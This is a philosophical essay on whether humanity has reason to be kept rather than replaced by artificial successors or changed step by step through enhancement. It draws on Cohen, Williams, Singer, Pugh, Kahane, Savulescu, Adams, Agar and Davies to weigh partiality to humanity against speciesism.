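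The bias would also stop favouring humanity over its successors once they had replaced it. Pugh and colleagues note that reasons of particular value are relative to a time, and they see no inconsistency in this. Artificial creatures who had replaced us could therefore think that we should have continued, and still have good reason not to make way for anyone else. Bader sees more of a problem with this relativity to time if particular value is an extra amount of value.

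Suppose that a community of artificial creatures already lives alongside human beings, and that there are enough resources for only one of the two communities to continue. Both already exist, so particular valuing gives us a reason to keep each of them. If the artificial community is more valuable, the visitor from another planet might well choose to save it. A human being who chose humanity instead would need a reason that the visitor does not have.

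## Is keeping humanity because "they are us" more than prejudice?

A human being who saved humanity instead of a more valuable artificial community could justify the choice by saying "they are us", which appeals to personal value. Pugh and colleagues think that reasons of personal value are usually stronger than reasons of particular value, so this may be the stronger of Cohen's two reasons for keeping human beings. But Cohen explained personal valuing with the example of an old eraser, and it isn't obvious how anyone could have that sort of tie to a species.

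In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) suggest that each of us may value our own features, or that human beings may collectively value the characteristics they have developed over a shared biological history.

An example from Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, fits the individual version. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Adams thinks that even if she would have had a happier life with them, as an adult she had no reason to wish for that life, because it would have contained very little of what she cared about in her actual one. Someone might turn down a happier personality on similar grounds. But this reason concerns one's own life. If the last generation of humans live out their lives unchanged and bring up artificial creatures instead of children, nobody has to give up anything of this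 kind, so only the collective version could count against their choice.

### The comparison with racism

Peter Singer uses the word *speciesism* for a bias towards one's own species, which he regards as a prejudice like racism or sexism. Personal valuing is hard to defend against this charge because, on Cohen's definition, the thing we value need not have merit. This is harmless when the thing is an eraser. But a white supremacist may also cherish the white race because it is his own, and nothing in the definition distinguishes his attachment from an attachment to humanity. Cohen put justice first, so he could condemn what the racist does, but he would then have to explain why favouring human beings is not also unjust.

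Some favouritism seems acceptable. Pugh and colleagues imagine that you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or your brother drowning on the other. You may be permitted to save your brother, though you would normally have to save the two. If the one person were a stranger of your own race, your shared race would not justify saving them instead of the two. Anyone who defends keeping humanity because "they are us" therefore has to show that sharing a species is more like being brothers than like sharing a race.

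### Williams and the burning building

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defended favouring human beings without claiming that they are better than anything else. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which creatures could be important or unimportant. People who favour human beings need only mean that humans are "more important to us", which is hardly surprising.

Williams also argued that this attitude has a different structure from racism. Few racists have thought that "he's black" was a reason in itself. Some discriminated without trying to justify it. Others, when pressed for a reason, made false claims about intelligence or character that served to protect their own position. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, Williams says, we send all the help we can without needing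 to know more about them (p. 142).

Singer thinks we should look at each individual's characteristics instead. The most important, on his view, is being a *person*, which roughly means being rational and aware of oneself as existing over time. Some humans are not persons in this sense, and some non-humans might be. Williams asks why these characteristics should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we care about them, then being human should matter too, since we also care about that. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the answer again depends on the cosmic point of view.

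*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* offers two replies to the argument about structure. First, racists could treat race as a basic reason that needs no support, and it is only by historical accident that they have usually offered rationalizations. Second, people have not had to justify favouring humans because, as far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that humans come first, and they all benefit from it. The victims of racism, by contrast, could always ask for a justification. Williams conceded that this was significant, and that the difference in structure did not prove the attitude innocent. Artificial successors could presumably ask for a justification too.

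Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by saying that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, so a merely possible racist is irrelevant. That is a fair reading of Williams, but we want to know whether the attitude is justified, and the possible racist matters to that question. If he says that "because he's white" is a basic reason for him, we need some ground for rejecting his reason and keeping ours.

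Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also use Savulescu's earlier variant of the burning building example. If we hear that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious, it is much less plausible that we should send all the help we can. They infer that in the original case we were responding to the assumption that the human beings inside were persons. In a further case, a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial, who is a person, is in another. If we can save only one, they think we must save the extraterrestrial.

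These cases show that being human does not explain how strongly we respond to a fire, though it may still count for something. Grau cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we do not eat our dead, which is hard to explain by what the dead can think or feel. In a footnote to the 2016 chapter, Pugh and colleagues allow that we might owe unconscious humans some effort, though they think being a person matters vastly more.

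Cohen could not adopt Williams's defence as it stands, because he thought that humanity's value gives even an outsider a reason to keep it, and Williams's rejection of the cosmic point of view seems to undermine that reason. They also understand "they are us" differently. Williams thinks being human is a reason that needs no further justification, while Cohen thinks the reason depends on a relation. That makes Cohen's version easier to defend if the relation is of the right kind.

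### Shared history and shared goods

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu look for such a relation among members of a nation, most of whom never meet. Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether caring more about one's own nation is like caring more about one's family or like caring more about one's race. According to *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Hurka thinks reasonable partiality has two bases: how far people have interacted and built a shared history, and how much good that history has produced.

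Shared history and goodness both matter. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrade, but it is an evil one, so he has no good reason to favour him. A clone of your wife might have all her good qualities, but you have no history with the clone. Fellow citizens have a history only in a loose sense, but together they may have created something as valuable as a national health service. Hurka thinks such goods can justify partiality, though it will be weaker than partiality between people who have achieved as much by working closely together.

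The human species seems to meet both conditions. Chimpanzees share the earlier part of our biological history, and domesticated animals have taken part in our culture, but only human beings have shared in the period in which we developed and used the capacities that make us persons. This history has produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. It has also produced terrible evils, but Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think, as many people do, that the good outweighs them.

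Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also offer a forward-looking reason. The philosopher John Cottingham defends any form of partiality that would have a place in most plausible accounts of human flourishing. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest that our lives have more meaning when we can see ourselves as part of an enterprise shared with other humans, including people we will never know. This reason doesn't apply to anyone who does not expect to benefit, though the reason based on shared history still does. In the 2016 chapter, they also point out that Cottingham's test would awkwardly approve of racial partiality if it happened to help people flourish.

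It is less clear that the two bases themselves exclude racial partiality. A racist could say that his race also has a long history and produced symphonies and scientific discoveries. The best answer seems to be that people of other races took part in that history, often under compulsion, so he is claiming for one group what many helped to make. Saying that only humans have shared in human history doesn't leave out anyone who helped in the same way. But this could change if artificial minds start doing science and writing novels alongside us.

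Williams noticed that many critically minded people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. If they are right, some of what is wrong with racism may be domination rather than partiality. We dominate other animals, so we would be right to suspect our partiality when it is our reason for neglecting their suffering. If we faced much more powerful successors, the same partiality might be the loyalty of a weaker group. But human beings have all the power until someone creates those successors.

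A further difficulty is that Hurka's bases support favouring the *members* of a group. A reason to help my fellow citizens is not necessarily a reason to make sure my country still has citizens after we are all dead. The last generation's choice makes no living human worse off, so partiality towards living humans gives us no reason to object to it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also need to claim that we have a reason to continue our shared enterprise. They are cautious about the whole account, noting that both Cottingham and Scheffler doubt that partiality to humanity makes sense. They admit that it may turn out to be speciesism under another name.

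### How strong is the reason?

If a human and an extraterrestrial are both trapped in the burning building, and both are persons, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think we may let partiality break the tie and save the human. They say partiality is weaker than our reasons to treat persons well, and they cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that it could justify doing only "marginally more" for members of our own species. In the 2016 chapter, they suggest that reasons based on what an individual is like may always take priority over partiality.

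*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* also describes a stronger form. Suppose we can save either humanity or an advanced alien civilization that is objectively more valuable. According to the paper, it is plausibly permissible to save humanity, "at least up to a point", just as someone may save her own family even if she could do more good elsewhere.

This is hard to combine with the idea that partiality only breaks ties. If the alien civilization is more valuable because it contains twice as many persons, there is no tie to break. You could save your brother rather than two strangers, so partiality can sometimes outweigh numbers. It would be more consistent to say that partiality to humanity has some weight, though less than partiality to a brother, and that a large enough difference in value overrides it. The paper does not specify how large the difference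 would have to be.

Others would give partiality less weight. Singer, whom Grau quotes, imagines a fair-minded judge who finds that removing our species is the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Singer thinks we should then reject our "tribal instincts" and accept the verdict. In an earlier essay of his own, Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

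Williams had imagined a gentler case, in which benevolent aliens are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, our cultural peculiarities. He thought that people who resisted would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already have. Grau complains that Savulescu justifies human resistance to hostile aliens by self-interest, which leaves open whether it could be *morally* justified. Grau suspects that the two sides have different sensibilities and that argument may never reconcile them.

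Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu mostly draw conclusions about what we *may* do, though they mention that on some views we would be obliged to save the human from the fire, as we might be obliged to save our own mother. If partiality is only permitted, a human who saves the alien civilization has done nothing wrong, and neither has a generation that decides to have artificial children.

Partiality also gives an impartial observer no reason to prefer humanity. The observer can see that humans have a reason to save themselves, and may therefore think it would be wrong to blame them for doing so or to stop them. But an artificial community with a good history could have the same sort of reason to save itself. Each community might then be justified in trying to survive, and the observer could not use partiality to decide which of them should have the resources.

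### Adams on loving what is not the best

Adams gives a reason for a group to continue, which Hurka's bases do not. Writing on the problem of evil, he argues that a perfectly good God could have made creatures less excellent than the best possible. He says he would strongly prefer preserving the human race to replacing it with "a more excellent species", and would "think none the worse of [himself] for the preference" (p. 62). He compares this with wanting Welsh culture to continue, even though something more excellent could grow with the space and resources it takes up. He says a good person will make real sacrifices "for the sake of what he loves", even if something else would be better.

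Someone who loves Welsh culture wants it to outlast its present members, so this reason does apply to the last generation. The reason also doesn't seem to depend on being a member. An English person can love Welsh culture, and the God of Adams's argument can love human beings without being human. The visitor from another planet could therefore acquire the reason by coming to love humanity. Here Adams is closer to Scheffler, who bases our reasons on what we value, than to Cohen, who remarks that "they are us".

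Adams also requires that what we love be good and worth loving, which rules out the white supremacist's attachment if what he loves is supremacy. But Adams is defending a preference, not arguing that everyone should share it. On the same grounds, someone who loved the prospect of artificial successors more than humanity need not think worse of themselves for it.

Another of Adams's examples comes closer to supporting a duty. In it, a society's members would on average be better off if they let it die out over several generations. Few of them want to be parents, and those few will have enough children only if everyone shares the cost. Adams thinks the society, or the whole human race, might still be justified in keeping its numbers up. If such a policy has been in force for generations, the people who now bear the cost would not exist without it. He suggests it might be unfair to the community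 for one of them to demand an end to the policy just when it becomes inconvenient.

The complaint of unfairness fits people who stop having children to save themselves trouble, but it applies less well to a generation that goes to just as much trouble for artificial children. Adams also says the policy must serve a desirable goal, so the argument cannot show by itself that keeping humanity going is desirable.

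### Would artificial successors be ours too?

*Why I am not a successionist* is a recent appeal to "us" against successionists, who think we should welcome replacement by superior AI. Its author compares humanity to a family. They would not have their relatives killed or sterilized to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and they describe the preference for their own kind as hardwired by biology. They object that successionists deny this preference altogether.

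One reader replied that they also had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed them, and worked hard to suppress it. Another thought this was a bad comparison, because we can distinguish impulses that sabotage our other aims from preferences we can keep without sacrificing anything. The first reader answered that keeping a preference for humans does mean sacrificing something, since a world with no room for sentient AI might contain less joy and variety.

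Both readers have a point. The biological origin of a preference doesn't justify it, but doesn't discredit it either. If it discredited the preference, we would have to give up loving our children. The family example adds little, since it would be wrong to kill or sterilize people anyway. The author needs to explain why the tie to other humans is worth honouring. One possible answer is that humans share a history that has produced great goods.

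In the comments, the author accepts that such a preference has limited reach, since it would be odd to tell a stranger to prefer your family to their own. The author hopes that most people share a preference for human descendants and will cooperate to protect them. This may be enough in politics, where people don't have to prove that what they love is best before defending it. Another reader added that anyone who asks us to sacrifice our children's future for an abstract good must meet a very high standard of proof. But none of this gives a reason to a successionist who lacks the preference.

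The reader who made the comparison with aggression also gave a reply that is harder to answer, accepting partiality but disputing who "we" are. People can love those who are not their biological kin, and the wiser successionists may be imagining successors whom we would love as we love our grandchildren. The reader would want to meet these successors before agreeing to anything.

The appeal to shared history has trouble excluding such successors. A newborn human has not taken part in that history either. She may belong to it because people will bring her up in it, but then an artificial creature that grew up with our languages, stories and mathematics would seem to belong too, as an adopted child belongs to a family. Or she may belong because she descends from people who took part. That would exclude the artificial creature, but only on biological grounds, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu say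 that a shared biological make-up is not enough for a valuable relationship. They could require both a cultural and a biological history, but they would then have to explain why the biological part matters so much when the creature fully shares the cultural part.

Grau's defence of Williams makes it even less certain who counts as one of us. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it, so we would still count both halves as human. This answers the objection to Williams, but it also means that being made of silicon need not prevent someone from being one of us. But Savulescu's silicon people have always lived among us. Creatures that a laboratory had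 designed to lack our faults, and that had never lived with us, might seem more like Williams's aliens. We also make weapons, so having made these creatures would not be enough to make them ours.

Even if artificial creatures became part of the family, it would not follow that there should be no more human children. Parents who adopt a son still have reason to care about their daughter. A successionist can answer that grandparents are always succeeded by their grandchildren eventually, and nobody thinks the family has therefore been lost. But ordinary grandparents don't have to choose between two kinds of grandchild. If Shiller is right that resources are too scarce for both kinds, partiality would favour whichever had the closer tie to us. Human children would have the advantage of a shared biological history, but by then people might have spent their lives among artificial creatures and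 love them just as much.

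## If humans change step by step, is humanity kept or replaced?

A generation that chooses artificial children over human ones knows what it is choosing. But people could also become quite unlike us by altering themselves a little at a time, without anyone deciding to end humanity. Cohen discusses two examples of altering human beings for the better, and neither appealed to him.

### Flesh and envy

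In one of Cohen's examples, a man has for some time been replacing defective parts of himself with perfect artificial substitutes. Much of him is already artificial, and he now checks what is still flesh, including some of his brain, and replaces whatever is defective. Cohen calls this "surely a ghastly scenario" (2011 text, p. 208). Pugh and colleagues connect Cohen's reaction with accepting the given, because he goes on to say that we should take certain things as they come. Quigley reads the example the same way.

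Particular valuing explains less of the reaction. If the substitutes do everything the flesh did, the man keeps his memories, his friends and his sense of humour, so he seems to be who he always was in Cohen's socio-cultural sense of identity. Replacing a part isn't ghastly in itself, since few people are horrified by an artificial hip. People may be disturbed because he inspects himself as a mechanic inspects a car, and would leave no part as it is. The example should then seem less ghastly if he had lost each part to disease and replaced it reluctantly, even though he would end up with the same body.

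The example of envy relies on both particular and personal valuing, because the "package" Cohen wants to keep makes us creatures who are valuable and whom "we personally cherish" (p. 209). Envy has no merit of its own, but it is part of something that has merit. Pugh and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that envy may be so closely tied to desirable traits such as competitiveness that nobody could remove one without the other. A maximizer could accept that reason, so to test Cohen's claim we have to assume that we could remove envy and leave everything else intact. The reason to keep envy then looks fairly weak. But Cohen objected only to losing *all* our bad features. Someone could agree with him and still remove bad features one at a time, first envy, then spite, then vanity, until none were left.

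### Enhancements that conserve

Some enhancements seem to help a conservative. Pugh and colleagues describe Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting many things he never did. Edward takes drugs that will give him thirty more years and stop him ageing. Ageing takes away hearing, memory and strength, so keeping them requires intervention, just as keeping an old building means replacing worn stone.

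A conservative might object that the present human lifespan is itself worth keeping. Pugh and colleagues answer that this lifespan is very recent, since for most of history most people died before forty. They see no reason why anything lost by lengthening lives should count more against doing so now than it did in the past, when it seems not to have counted at all.

Pugh and colleagues' other case uses Cohen's own example against him. Charles's pathological envy is straining his marriage to Charlotte, and neither anger management nor psychotherapy has helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up one existing feature to keep an existing marriage that matters far more to him. Charlotte is not disloyal if she hopes the drug will work, because wanting to change someone is different from wanting to replace him. Parents similarly accept their children as they are while trying to improve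 them. Pugh and colleagues admit there is a limit, since it would be odd to love someone as a particular person and strongly wish he were completely different.

They also point out that the couple are not trying to remove envy from humanity. But if every couple with this problem did the same, and then couples with milder versions of it, there might eventually be very little envy left.

In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies (2017) cites several philosophers who defend enhancement from a conservative perspective. One of them, John Danaher, goes further than Pugh and colleagues. He starts from the premise that we ought to keep our present values even if another set might be better. Automation threatens several of these values. A skill that a surgeon spent decades acquiring loses its point when the hospital buys a more precise robot. Citizens cannot follow or take part in government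 decisions that officials leave to opaque algorithms. In private life, people who let software do things for them achieve less themselves and may lose the ability to do those things. Drugs or implants that steadied the surgeon's hands and improved everyone's concentration could help people keep up, so Danaher concludes that we should give priority to developing them.

Danaher accepts that it might be ideal for a conservative to resist both the robots and the implants, but thinks automation is too entrenched in business and government for people to resist it everywhere.

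Danaher's premise differs slightly from Cohen's. Cohen wanted to keep valuable things, whereas a set of values could survive the loss of every particular thing that now has them. If it matters only that somebody does skilled and meaningful work, artificial successors could do it. Danaher could answer that surgery is a particular tradition and that this surgeon's career is a particular career. But if the robots keep improving, the surgeons will need one enhancement after another to keep up. The tradition would survive only because its members kept changing, and the argument doesn't specify a point at which they should stop.

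### Plumbing and a glass tower

Installing plumbing changed All Souls College without threatening its identity. Pugh and colleagues contrast this with building a beautiful but incongruous glass tower in the middle of the main quad. They call a change *organic* if it is compatible with respecting existing value.

Whether a change is organic depends less on its speed than on continuity in form and function, and on whether it ruptures "our sense of heritage" with the thing. A new quad in the old style could be organic, but one that looked entirely modern would not be. Electricians could wire the college unobtrusively in a week, while the tower would spoil the quad even if the builders took a century over it. Pugh and colleagues do suspect that some changes to a thing's core features cannot be organic if they happen quickly.

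Humans have already changed in ways that nobody regrets. Average IQ scores have risen over the past few generations, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over history. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's conservative has no reason to resist an enhancement that is organic and leaves our essential features alone. By contrast, they discuss Robert Sparrow's suggestion, meant to discredit the whole idea of enhancement, that ensuring all newborns were female could count as one. They say the conservative bias can explain what would be wrong with this even if the outcome were better, because it would be a radical break with human life as it has been.

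Even a break of that kind could be justified if the consequences of avoiding it were bad enough. Pugh and colleagues think that the bias would be outweighed if, for example, changing human nature were the only way to stop a small group from destroying the human race.

They also think the bias may favour enhancements without synthetic parts, even when synthetic parts would do more good. A mood-enhancing pill only adjusts substances already in the brain, whereas the man in Cohen's example swaps flesh for something else. They find this the most interesting implication of Cohen's view for enhancement, but they don't explain why synthetic parts should be inorganic. This condition therefore seems to restate Cohen's reaction to the man, and people who don't share that reaction have little reason to accept the condition.

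### What we might stop caring about

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps our abilities within or close to the present human range, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Agar acknowledges that the boundary may be vague.

Agar fears that radically enhanced people would no longer care about what we care about. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he observes that we value Jane Austen's fiction for its insight into human beings. Readers with much greater powers might find little in it. Agar also discusses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people" who have no emotions and are glad of it. He thinks becoming a pod person would be a mistake for a human being, even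 one who knew they would be satisfied afterwards.

Davies thinks the worry is real but doubts that it has much to do with species. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, and have reason to prevent it, even though she would still be human. Davies therefore restates the worry in terms of what each person values, and focuses on close relationships. Agar predicts that someone who became vastly more intelligent would lose interest in an unenhanced partner, and that a couple who both enhanced themselves would probably grow apart. Davies is less pessimistic. A music lover who outgrows Bach will probably still love music, and unequal partners can still enjoy food, sport and travel together. The risk gives many people a reason to hesitate, though not a decisive one. It also arises only with very powerful enhancements, whose benefits may be large enough to outweigh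 it.

Longer life seems less of a threat than radical cognitive enhancement. Agar argued that people who did not age would avoid even a trip to the cinema, because they could lose centuries of life in a fatal accident. Davies doubts that people would reason this way, but adds that even if they did, they would still love their partners and want to go out with them. Radical cognitive enhancement could change how they felt about their partners. This gives a conservative good reason to worry less about Edward's drug than about a drug that made Edward a genius.

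Davies's restatement makes the worry one about personal valuing. It gives no reason against enhancement to people who dislike who they are, or who would gladly give up their relationships for what it offers. But Agar's point about Austen may also apply to humanity as a bearer of value. If caring about certain things is part of what makes humanity what it is, humanity could end while its members went on living and having children.

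### A hundred small steps

Danaher asked Agar why the change could not be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. *Weak transhumanism* similarly proposes reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements, so that nobody's identity splits into a "before" and an "after".

Suppose each generation gives its children one modest improvement, such as a better memory, less need for sleep, a milder temper or a more durable heart. Parents and children get on as well as they do now. After a hundred generations, the descendants have no flesh, never fall in love, and find our novels childish. Someone with this bias who considers the steps one by one may never object, because each change is organic. Each generation also starts from what it has inherited, so what it wants to keep has already changed.

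Davies replies to a similar objection by separating how fast a change happens from how far it goes. In Davies's example, a young couple who are deeply in love go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes an arrangement for impressing voters, and by the end they regard their early love as naïve. The change is gradual, and they regret nothing. But if they had foreseen it at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

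This is convincing about the couple, who lose something they once had. Across the generations, perhaps nobody loses anything they had, so the comparison works only if humanity itself lasts through them and can be lost. A statue is a closer comparison. Suppose a sculptor recuts *David* into the more beautiful *Eve* by removing one chip a year for a thousand years. No single chip destroys *David*, but *David* is gone at the end. If there was a reason not to do this in a day, doing it slowly does not remove that reason. A conservative should therefore judge the whole plan as well as each chip. Someone who foresaw the hundredth generation could object to the plan while finding nothing wrong with a single step, such as a better memory.

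It also follows that the same step may matter more later in the series. Suppose we could make a hundred improvements, and have a reason of strength 2 to make each one. If each would involve a loss of only 1 if it came first, they all seem well worth making when judged that way. But if making all of them would end humanity, and that would be a loss of 500, the average loss per step must be 5. Some steps must therefore involve a much greater loss than they would have at the start. For example, a milder temper may be a serious loss in people who have already given up most of their other passions, even if it would be harmless in people who are otherwise like us.

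Gradual change often happens without a plan that anyone could object to. No generation of Latin speakers decided to abandon the language as it turned into French, and it would be strange to accuse any of them of destroying it. Our remote ancestors became us in a similar way, and few of us wish they had prevented it, though we are hardly neutral, since we are the result. If those ancestors were valuable and could have foreseen us, Cohen's view implies that they had some reason to stay as they were, just as we now have a reason to keep what replaced them.

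### Where does keeping end?

Under Cohen's socio-cultural sense of identity, Edward is fairly clearly still one of us and the hundredth generation probably is not, but this sense does not settle the case of the fortieth. That alone is not a serious objection, since *David* and *Eve* are different statues even though no particular chip turns one into the other.

A more serious problem is that the answer may depend on whom we ask. Davies thinks that identity in Cohen's sense involves at least how we conceive of ourselves, and Pugh and colleagues refer to our *sense* of heritage. Every generation in the series, including the hundredth, would call itself human, regard its parents as its own kind, and say that the heritage was unbroken. Artificial creatures that had replaced us all at once might say the same if they had learned to think of themselves as our heirs. A feeling of continuity therefore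 cannot be enough for humanity to have been kept.

It would be better to compare the first generation directly with the last, and ask how they live and what they care about. A fellow from the first century of All Souls would be baffled by its computers, but would probably recognize a community of scholars with a library and a chapel. We might find nothing that familiar in the hundredth generation. This comparison makes the question clearer but doesn't always answer it, because people can still disagree about which features count, as Cohen's professors did about doctoral students.

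It also doesn't tell anyone where to stop. Davies suggests this may not matter much, and imagines an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. People who always go on to the next stretch never sit down and enjoy it. Most of us would stop somewhere, knowing that a few yards either way would have done as well. Agar thinks life is better if it settles at what we now call adulthood. Davies agrees that a settled period is valuable, but sees no reason it has to come at the present human stage.

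The beach example shows that a stopping place can be sensible even if it is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives no reason to stop near the entrance. Cohen's bias gives one, because we start with the valuable thing that already exists. How early we should stop depends on how strong the bias is, which Cohen did not say. Also, unlike friends who walk down the beach together, each generation begins where the last one sat down, and may reasonably think that a few more yards would do no harm.
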